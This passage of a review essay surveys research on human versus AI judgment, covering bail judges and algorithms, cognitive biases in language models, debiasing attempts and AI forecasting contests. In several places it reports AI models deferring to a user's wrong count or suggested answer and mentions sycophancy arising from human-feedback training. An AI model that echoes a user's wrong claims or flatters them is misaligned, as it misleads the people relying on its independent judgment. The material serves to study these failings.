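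The 25 per cent limit is calculated from other judges' results. Courts assign defendants to judges almost at random, so a lenient judge's defendants from group B should be much like the stricter judge's. Suppose the lenient judge releases 95 of every 100, and 10 of them miss court. Even if the other five would all have missed court too, the total is at most 15 in 100. If the stricter judge releases 60 of every 100 and 5 of them miss court, at most 10 of the 40 she jails would have missed court, which is 25 per cent.

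Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges who had heard the most cases. The correction in the last column allows for some judges failing by chance when many are tested.

| Facts that may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

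The earlier estimate that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes comes from the lowest figure, five judges in 25. It is a minimum because the test can miss small or rare mistakes. It is also based on the busiest judges, who may not be typical of the 265 in the data. The judges who failed the test made their worst errors with defendants whose predicted risk was very high or very low.

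These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Rambachan supplies the kind of assumption they say is necessary. He assumes that judges think it bad to release someone who misses court and bad to jail someone who would have turned up, which rules out a judge with reversed preferences. The exclusion restriction is also partly a view about how judges ought to decide. New York law required them to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so it is reasonable to call a judge mistaken if her decisions can be defended only by supposing that she ignored that law. A critic who thinks judges may consider more than that could reject the conclusion without disputing the data.

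Other researchers have looked for ways to assume less. *Revealed Information* (2024) gives a method for finding every combination of preferences and prior beliefs about reoffending that could explain a judge's decisions if the judge had some information about the risk. This may leave several possible explanations, but it rules out others. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers how well an algorithm could do when some outcomes are missing. If the judge may have seen things that the records lack, the method gives only a range of answers. An exact answer requires assuming, in effect, that this unrecorded knowledge doesn't matter.

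Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who had failed the test. He scored each set of decisions by combining the number of missed court dates with the number of people in jail, and assumed the worst about the outcomes he couldn't observe. When the algorithm decided only the cases with very high or very low predicted risk, it did at least as well as the judges and up to 20 per cent better. When it decided every case, it did better than the judges or as much as 25 per cent worse, depending on how much weight the score gave to jailing someone unnecessarily compared with releasing someone who missed court.

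A likely reason is that the judges knew useful things about the defendants in the middle of the range, such as how they had behaved in court, which the algorithm couldn't take into account. Replacing judges who had passed the test could also make the results worse. An AI that found clear mistakes in a judge's extreme cases and therefore overruled her in every case would lose what she knew about the defendants in the middle.

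## Whether AI systems share human biases

An AI could learn exactly how early a manager's estimated dates are and still give dates that are too early itself. The argument's fourth premise is that a strong predictor does not share the errors it finds in people. Researchers can test this quite directly by giving a language model the same questions that psychologists gave to students and asking each one hundreds of times.

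### How a machine could acquire biases or avoid them

In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text written mostly by people. If people's estimates tend to stay close to the last number they saw, a model that predicts their writing well will produce estimates that do the same.

Developers then train the model further. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare its answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. Raters may prefer answers that agree with them, which can produce sycophancy, and raters who share a bias may likewise prefer answers that reflect it. The training text also contains many descriptions of the classic experiments on bias, and a model that has learned that most people take a certain gamble may take it too.

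*Instructed to Bias* (2023) found biases in instruction-tuned models that were absent or weaker in the untuned versions, but left open where those biases came from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) addressed that question by giving the same pretrained models the same instruction tuning several times, changing only the random choices in the process, and scoring every version on 32 biases. It also compared models that shared their pretraining with models that shared only their instruction data. The models with the same pretraining had more similar biases, so the human text used in pretraining seems to be the main source, while later training changes how strongly each bias appears.

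Some parts of training should work against human errors. Developers reward reasoning models for correct answers to checkable questions, so copying a human mistake earns no reward. Unlike the hospital manager, a model has no bonus to lose. It can also easily spend more time on a question, so it need not stop adjusting early, as Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues think people do when they anchor.

A model can also pass a test because the test was in its training text. The conjunction fallacy is mistakenly judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In a famous puzzle, people read about a woman and decide whether she is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision-making model called Jev answered the original puzzle correctly all 500 times but got an edited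 version with the same logic wrong all 500 times. Its perfect score on the original probably came from familiarity with the puzzle. A single pair of questions can't show how common this is, but newly written questions are clearly better evidence of whether a model has a bias than well-known ones.

### Longer thinking

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive judgment, which slower reasoning can correct. If reasoning models work similarly, they should become less biased the longer they think. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

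Kraishan used 30 short scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, confirmation bias, the framing effect, loss aversion (minding a loss more than an equal gain), escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing plan because of what one has already put in) and availability (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind). Each scenario had a control version and a version with the feature that triggers the bias in people. The models answered each version ten times in each setting, on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The reasoning models had thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). Kraishan made 12,350 calls to the models.

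The signed bias score for each scenario is:

s = k × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, depending on which way the trigger moves people. Suppose the model picks option 4 on average in the control version of an 11-option question, and 5.6 after a high anchor, which raises people's answers. The score is (5.6 − 4) / (11 − 1), or +0.16. A negative score means the model moved the opposite way from people.

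| Bias | Average signed score | Clear across its five scenarios? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Availability | −0.04 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | No |
| Framing effect | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | No |

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, escalation and confirmation bias leaned the opposite way in all seven, although only the framing result was statistically clear.

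Reasoning models were not less biased than the others. Their shifts were 0.03 larger on average, ignoring direction, a difference that chance could easily produce. The shifts did not reliably shrink as the models thought for longer. Kraishan counted the tokens each model actually used, because the token limits controlled usage poorly. Claude averaged between 437 and 620 tokens, far below the larger limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 regardless of the limit, and R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded theirs.

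Anchoring was no weaker when models thought the most than when they didn't think at all. This counts against the hope that ample thinking time would remove the bias. It fits the idea that models copy anchoring from human text, though training may also have taught them to stop thinking early.

Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering seemed to reduce anchoring slightly. When Kraishan tested this, anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth of the effect. The reduction just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

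The study used only five scenarios per bias, most of the models were small or are now old, and none of them averaged much more than 3,400 tokens of thinking in any setting. Kraishan's measure also counts any shift between the two versions as an error, on the assumption that the difference between them should not matter. But Kraishan notes that a model that always picked the option with the best average payoff would produce the same reversal on the loss aversion questions, so the largest "bias" in the table may consist partly of correct answers. This weakens the finding that reasoning models are no less biased, but it does not affect the result for anchoring.

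Two medical studies also found that reasoning gives incomplete protection. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* tested two models, with and without reasoning, on 1,273 case descriptions designed to trigger seven biases. Reasoning did not consistently prevent bias in either model. In *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, one reasoning model avoided six of ten biases, but its recommendations hardly varied and differed clearly from those of 2,507 practising physicians. Giving the same answer every time removes noise, but it also makes a rigid model look unbiased.

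### Beliefs and preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of question that Kraishan's average combines. Questions about belief, such as how probable an event is given some evidence, have a correct answer. Questions about preference ask which option the model would choose, and the answers are judged on consistency.

In one preference question, you receive $1,000, then choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In another, you receive $2,000, then choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both questions, you can finish with $1,500 for certain or toss a coin for either $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the certain amount in the first and the gamble in the second.

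Bini and colleagues tested older and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all from 2023 and 2024. On questions about preferences, the more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, the more advanced models answered less like people and more often correctly. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

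The same split appeared in more realistic tasks. In one, the models forecast a series of numbers in which each value partly depends on the one before. People expect a high value to last longer than it does, and so did the smaller models, while the larger ones made nearly accurate forecasts. In another, the models saw charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models behaved more like people in this task, because the striking parts of a chart influenced them more. INFORMS's *AI Thinks Like Us* describes a similar change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with GPT-4 more human in some areas and more accurate in others.

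Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback teaches models people's preferences, while more data and computing power help models find statistically correct answers. The researchers did not test either explanation.

The difference matters because the claim about advanced AI is mainly about beliefs. A machine that forecasts the series correctly can correct a person's forecast even if it would take the same odd gambles. But a recommendation also depends on preferences. An adviser with the human pattern might tell a client to take the certain amount or the gamble depending on whether the client had described the money as a gain or a loss. It might also be slow to point out the inconsistency, since its own choices would be inconsistent in the same way.

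The later models Kraishan tested do not seem to continue the trend on preferences, because their answers to the framing and loss aversion questions leaned away from the human pattern. But Bini and colleagues used famous puzzles and Kraishan used management scenarios, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the models.

### Copying what people do

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, investigated how models might pick up a bias from descriptions of human behaviour. They used GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. In one study, they told the models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth the same, and that people would rather have 12 Tenits than 11 Tanas. People with no preference between the currencies would also choose the larger amount, so this isn't evidence that people prefer Tenits. The models favoured Tenits anyway, about as strongly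 as in another study where the reported choices (such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas) did show a real preference.

In another study, on loss aversion, Yechiam and Tarabeih told AI models about an experiment in which people either avoided losses or sought gains, and the models' own choices shifted in the same direction. The shift was almost the same whether they described the experiment as having 10,583 participants or 43.

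Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models the abstracts of real papers on loss aversion. One paper estimated that people weigh a loss 1.96 times as heavily as an equal gain, and another estimated 1.07 times. GPT-4o's own figure was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after the first and 1.04 after the second. Qwen's figures moved the same way but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies, because a model copies the behaviour even when the paper describes it as a mistake.

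The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the paper, which a model could reasonably have taken as a request to answer like the people described. The models also read the papers just before answering, and reading a paper among billions of pages during pretraining may have quite a different effect. The currency study avoids the first problem and shows more convincingly that these models copied choices without working out what the choices meant.

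The models also copied people less when doing so lowered the expected payoff. People's taste in currencies changed 37.5 per cent of the models' choices when following it left the expected payoff unchanged, and 17 per cent when following it halved the payoff.

### Tests of newer models

The most recent evidence comes from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), which tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings, along with two weaker models. Jhang published the plan in October 2026, before the main data collection.

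Some classic biases had nearly disappeared in the models. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only an 8.3 per cent chance of having the disease, because healthy people are so much more common. People often give a far higher figure, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. The models' answers to such questions were almost exactly right. On average, Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini Flash rated an event combined with another as less likely than the event alone, as logic requires. Jhang also found no clear status quo bias.

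People who know how something turned out tend to overstate how likely it had seemed, which is called hindsight bias. Jhang asked models how likely an outcome was, then told them in a separate conversation that it had happened and asked them to put that aside and judge from the situation alone. In all three newer models, the second probability was on average a few points lower than the first, the opposite of the human bias.

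Jhang tested anchoring by asking for quantities with known values after showing the model a number 1.5 times too high or too low. In some cases, the prompt said that the number came from a random generator. Jhang's index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the model's estimates move as far as the numbers do:

index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

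If the true distance between two cities is 600 km, the model is shown either 900 or 400 before estimating it. Estimates of 620 and 590 would give an anchoring index of about 0.06, because they differ by 30 km while the numbers shown differ by 500. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 had small indices for random numbers, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95, meaning that it almost repeated the numbers it was shown. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini Flash could already give so many of the true values that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. The result is weak evidence about questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as how long a new booking system will take.

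Numbers in a prompt can greatly affect the answers of even fairly capable models. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested models by asking them to find and count errors. When the prompt gave a count that was too high, GPT and Claude models repeated it exactly in 93 to 100 per cent of their answers, while Gemini models never did. The user's count is a claim about the task rather than an irrelevant number, so the GPT and Claude models may have been trusting the user too much instead of anchoring.

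Many AI systems now search for evidence instead of answering from a prompt. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about invented people and events. The models could search a small collection of documents, some of which supported a wrong answer.

When the search results listed the document supporting the wrong answer first instead of second, Opus 5 gave that answer 26 percentage points more often and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. Xiao and Yu found no such effect for nine of the ten models when they put all the evidence in the prompt. The models had only three steps for searching and reading, so a model that searched once and opened two documents might have read just one on each side. Trusting the higher-ranked one in that case isn't obviously unreasonable. But when the document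 supporting the wrong answer came first, Opus 5 opened one supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those trials, but it did in 43 per cent of the others.

Xiao and Yu also gave the models a record of ten steps of work that had made no progress. Most models were then less likely to change their approach than after an equally long record of neutral work, by 15 points for Opus 5 and 63.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. This resembles escalation of commitment in humans. A well-known explanation of that bias is that people feel responsible for their earlier decisions. But describing the work as somebody else's rather than the model's own made no detectable difference, so the models probably persisted for another reason.

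In a third test, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, while the accuracy of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did not fall. GPT-5.6 Sol found evidence against the wrong answer much less often than when nobody had suggested one. It seems to have searched like Wason's students, who tested the rule they already had in mind, though trust in the user could also explain part of the fall.

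### Attempts to correct the biases

One simple remedy is to warn the model about bias. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (2024), Wang and Redelmeier tested AI models on ten biases in medical cases and found that the models' biases could be larger than those of practising clinicians. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (2025), they gave one of OpenAI's GPT models ten medical cases, with and without an instruction to keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning. With the warning, the answers were 50 per cent longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9 per cent and none of the ten biases disappeared.

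Glover's *In the era of AI, cognitive biases are not exclusive to humans* reports that an AI model's answers named the correct bias only 5 per cent of the time. They most often discussed anchoring, which was irrelevant to all ten cases. A doctor reading these answers could easily have mistaken the extra discussion for extra care. The model was old, and a stronger one might recognise the right bias, but the study is a good reason to judge a remedy for bias by the final answers.

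Bini and colleagues told a model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows standard decision theory, and its answers improved modestly on both beliefs and preferences. Adding further useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases.

People can sometimes improve an estimate by averaging several guesses, and Jhang tried a similar method on AI models. Each model gave five estimates with a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted average. The effects varied by model. The method reduced Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised the index of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. Of 45 planned tests, only one showed an effect clearly larger than the minimum that Jhang had decided would matter, and that effect was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b had information that an outcome had happened, it should have given a probability near 100 per cent,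 but asking for five estimates increased its error by about 10 points. Five guesses in a single reply are not independent, so averaging does not remove an error they share.

Telling models how to search also had mixed results. After models had received a wrong suggestion, Xiao and Yu told them to look for evidence against their leading answer. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though it read more of the opposing evidence.

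A more invasive method alters the model's internal activations. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations when a prompt encouraged a bias and when it discouraged it, then subtracted a direction derived from the difference while the model was answering. This reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent in versions of Llama and Qwen. Llama's other abilities barely changed, but Qwen's scores on other abilities fell by up to 19 percentage points when the method targeted biases of judgment, such as anchoring. Warnings in the prompt worked well against the habit of choosing the first option listed, but made biases of judgment slightly worse.

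### A passing defect, a lasting inheritance or different errors

Some of this evidence suggests that bias in AI is a defect of weak models that will go away as models improve. Bini and colleagues found that larger models did better on questions about beliefs, and the newest models in Jhang's tests made almost no errors with base rates. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The models gave biased answers between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of the time, and larger ones tended to be less biased.

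Those percentages probably overstate the errors. In one example from Knipper and colleagues, the model has to say which of two people is a therapist and which is an electrician, when one wears overalls and the other smart clothes. The researchers count it as biased to pick the person in smart clothes as the therapist, but clothes are real evidence about people's jobs, and a very well-informed reasoner would make the same choice.

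The philosopher David Thorstad is optimistic partly for reasons of this kind. On the website of Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, he describes optimists who argue that many supposed biases do not exist, make no clear sense, or are desirable when properly understood. His paper *Cognitive bias in large language models* combines cautious optimism with "anti-Panglossian meliorism". Thorstad rejects the belief of Dr Pangloss, in Voltaire's *Candide*, that everything is for the best, and accepts that some well-documented biases are real and need correcting. Anchoring seems to be one of them, since it appeared in every model that Kraishan tested.

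Others expect AI systems to keep human biases because every language model learns from human writing. The evidence that biases come mainly from pretraining supports this view, but it doesn't show that the biases are permanent. Human writing is full of base-rate neglect, yet the newest models have almost stopped making that mistake on problems with clearly stated numbers. Biases seem more likely to persist on questions whose answers developers can't check, because training can't easily reward the right answer.

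Kraishan argues that checking these systems against the list of human biases is the wrong approach. A reviewer who asks whether framing influences a model the way it influences people will answer no, and may miss that the wording moves the model's answers just as far in the opposite direction. Jhang's result on hindsight fits this view, as does the search agents' tendency to persist with work that was not theirs. *OptimismBench* (2026) offers another possible example. Claude Opus 4.6 never committed the conjunction fallacy in its tests. However, a stated probability should move steadily in one direction as a cause gets stronger, and Opus 4.6's moved the wrong way in 29 per cent of comparisons. Some of these reversals may be noise, especially where the true probabilities were close together.

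The idea that AI systems make different errors from people fits the tests of newer models better than the other two ideas do, although the evidence for it consists of small effects and few questions. If it is right, the fourth premise holds for most biases, and the argument depends more on how large the AI's own errors are. Anchoring is the most troublesome case because people and AI systems seem to share it. If the hospital manager shows an AI her estimate of fourteen weeks and asks whether it is realistic, the AI's own estimate may shift towards hers, and its agreement will look like independent support. She would learn more by giving it the list of unfinished work and asking for an estimate before she mentions her own.

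## How AI judgment compares with the best human judgment

The argument's fifth premise is that a strong predictor's advantage holds in the domains that matter, which requires it to make smaller errors there than good human judges do. One way to check this is to ask AI systems and skilled people to predict the same events and compare their accuracy. Researchers have done this since 2024 with thousands of questions, mostly about politics, business and the economy, and most of the answers are known within months.

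### The Brier score

Researchers usually grade these predictions with the Brier score. They count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between the outcome and the stated probability, so lower scores are better. If the chance of rain really is 70 per cent, the average score depends on the forecast like this:

| Forecast | Score if it rains (70%) | Score if it stays dry (30%) | Average score |
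|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

A forecast of 0.5 is too cautious and one of 0.9 is too confident, and the two mistakes cost the same. For a forecast f of an event with true probability p, the average score is:

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from chance and is 0.21 for this event. The second part is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when f equals p. A superintelligence that knew the probability exactly would therefore still score 0.21 on average.

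Some of what looks like chance is missing information, though. Suppose 70 per cent of booking systems like the hospital's are ready on time. An observer who knows only this can't average better than 0.21. Another observer also knows which half of the projects use a reliable supplier, and that those have a 90 per cent chance of being on time while the rest have a 50 per cent chance. That observer can average 0.17, halfway between 0.09 and 0.25. More information can keep lowering the score until only real unpredictability remains, and nobody knows where that point is for most human affairs. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to the Hindustan Times.

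Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think people are already near the limit in forecasting. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, on geopolitical events such as elections. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, quotes the prediction and admits it has no decisive answer.

A later post, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, gives about 70 per cent odds that AI will go far beyond the best people. Some of the pessimism about forecasting comes from sports, where leagues work hard to keep results uncertain. Prediction markets, in which people bet on events, beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by only 0.04 Brier points on sports. Professional forecasters at the website Metaculus beat it by 0.13 on questions that are mostly geopolitical. The constant guess scores 0.25 and a perfect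 score is 0, so those professionals score about 0.12, and an AI could improve on them by at most that much. The two sides disagree about how much of the 0.12 is due to chance.

### ForecastBench

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced ForecastBench, a set of 1,000 forecasting questions that a program generates and regularly updates. The models answer before the events happen, so they can't have read the outcomes in their training text. In the original test, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best models.

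By July 2026 that lead had probably gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the start-up Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 41 per cent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because the tests could miss a modest real difference.

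Half of the questions are dataset questions, about records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for dataset questions. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

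However, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's published data, shows that the human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. The newer systems answered none of the same questions, as the institute confirmed to Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch therefore calls for a contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time.

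The institute adjusts for difficulty when it compares the two groups. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market's price from the forecaster's score. On the 57 questions settled so far, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters did better by 0.017. This comparison could mislead if the market is easier to beat on some sets of questions. Dominus found that it is, but correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' result by less than 0.001.

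That correction can't show how well superforecasters would do today or in their usual conditions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone on ForecastBench and hardly updated their forecasts, while research on superforecasting has found that teams do better than individuals. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### People and bots on the same questions

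Metaculus runs the kind of contest that Hatch asks for, but with its own professionals, whom he does not regard as equivalent to Good Judgment's superforecasters. In its spring tournament, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions (Metaculus, 2026). The bots were built on language models, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. The table uses later figures from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

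| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no clear progress for a year, then nearly caught up with the professionals. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). Individually, the professionals still did better, with four of the ten beating every bot, down from nine in the spring.

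This comparison is better evidence than ForecastBench about the gap in 2026, because the two teams faced the same questions. It suggests that a group of the best bots is about as accurate as a group of very good people over a few months. Adding weaker bots made the group less accurate, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup is a more public forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had together raised more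 than $15 million.

But the human entrants in the Cup are not necessarily the best in the world. Luck also matters a lot, because a season has only about fifty questions. Partway through the summer season, only four of the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. A cheap bot can beat hundreds of keen forecasters in the Cup, but the tournament against the professionals is the better guide to how bots compare with the best.

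### Choosing between new products

Forecasting contests mostly use questions about public events. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested a judgment that investors make, picking new products that will attract money. The researchers took 30 American technology projects that were raising funds on Kickstarter and wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each. They published all the predictions before anyone knew how much the projects would raise.

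Each language model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking. They also divided the same comparisons among 346 managers and pooled the managers' choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects by hand, on camera and without a computer. The table shows how well each ranking matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what guessing would give.

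| Who ranked the projects | Match with the real ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The best model beat the managers by more than luck could plausibly explain. Its lead over the best investor was less certain (p = 0.063), and because it was the best of about 20 models, some of its score is probably luck. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, but only with models. The scores were somewhat lower, though several of the same models did well.

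The managers did much better when judged by how much money their top choices raised. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85 per cent as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's choices. For several models, the figure was also above 83 per cent. Someone investing in a few projects cares more about finding the big successes than about ordering the failures, and for that purpose the crowd of managers was about as good as the best models.

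When Csaszar and colleagues averaged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the match fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Both rankings were already finished, so this is little evidence about people who consult a model while they think. The investors also worked from short summaries, without their usual advantages, such as meeting the founders.

### Market prices, data lookup and commercial interests

ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price of each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system could score well by copying that price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

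Dominus measured how much the price adds to a score on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

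Most of the test models' apparent skill came from the price, and they would have done better by copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 were clearly worse than the price. With that many entries, a few will look good by luck, and once Dominus allowed for this, none was clearly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that they deserve a separate test because other people had already singled them out, and both pass it. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high rank on much of the same data, so its pass is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

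The objection undermines the idea that a high score on ForecastBench's market questions reflects independent judgment. It doesn't explain why Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, because they saw the price too. It also doesn't apply in the same way to the contest between bots and professionals, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts.

People also object that AI systems do well by looking up data. Good Judgment cites a market question about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which can be answered mostly by checking temperature records. Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster's newsletter, replies that judgment matters less in forecasting than it seems to, because people often use it when a proper analysis would take too long, and an AI can do that analysis. For one question, a bot from the start-up Preseen read Amharic election results in documents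 from Ethiopia's electoral board.

This reply is convincing for questions where the relevant records exist, but less so for new situations, where there may be little to look up. The spring 2026 contest offers weak support for that distinction. The bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but only 21 of the questions were numerical and nine were multiple choice.

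Many of the people making these arguments have a commercial interest in them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and *Telling the Future* is by a writer who works with Preseen. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes how Preseen, Mantic and FutureSearch offer AI forecasts to customers such as hedge funds. Their claims are still worth checking individually. Good Judgment was right that the human baseline was two years old. But it also wrote in its July 2026 post that the Metaculus professionals had led the models "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, when their lead in the two 2026 tournaments was very small.

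The start-ups point to trading profits, which don't depend on a benchmark's design. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is hard to explain by luck alone, although newspapers are less likely to cover people who lost money with similar bots. The profit may be better evidence of the AI's speed than of its insight. The founder told Astral Codex Ten that he could not do it again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

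### Questions that the contests leave out

People making decisions usually want to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. This calls for conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins the election. A November 2026 Astral Codex Ten post reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

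Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose hospital managers add engineers only to projects already in trouble. Extra engineers raise a troubled project's chance of finishing on time from 20 to 30 per cent, while healthy projects have an 80 per cent chance without them. A forecaster could correctly say that a project is much less likely to finish on time if the manager adds engineers. A manager who therefore decided not to add them to a troubled project would reduce its chance of finishing on time, because the low figure comes from the trouble that led managers to add engineers.

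A causal forecast has to separate the effect of a decision from the reasons people make it. An AI could try to do this by making many conditional forecasts that hold other facts fixed, such as whether a project was already in trouble. At least one company does something similar, but Astral Codex Ten found no studies of how well it works. In real life, nobody sees what would have happened if the decision had been different, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again.

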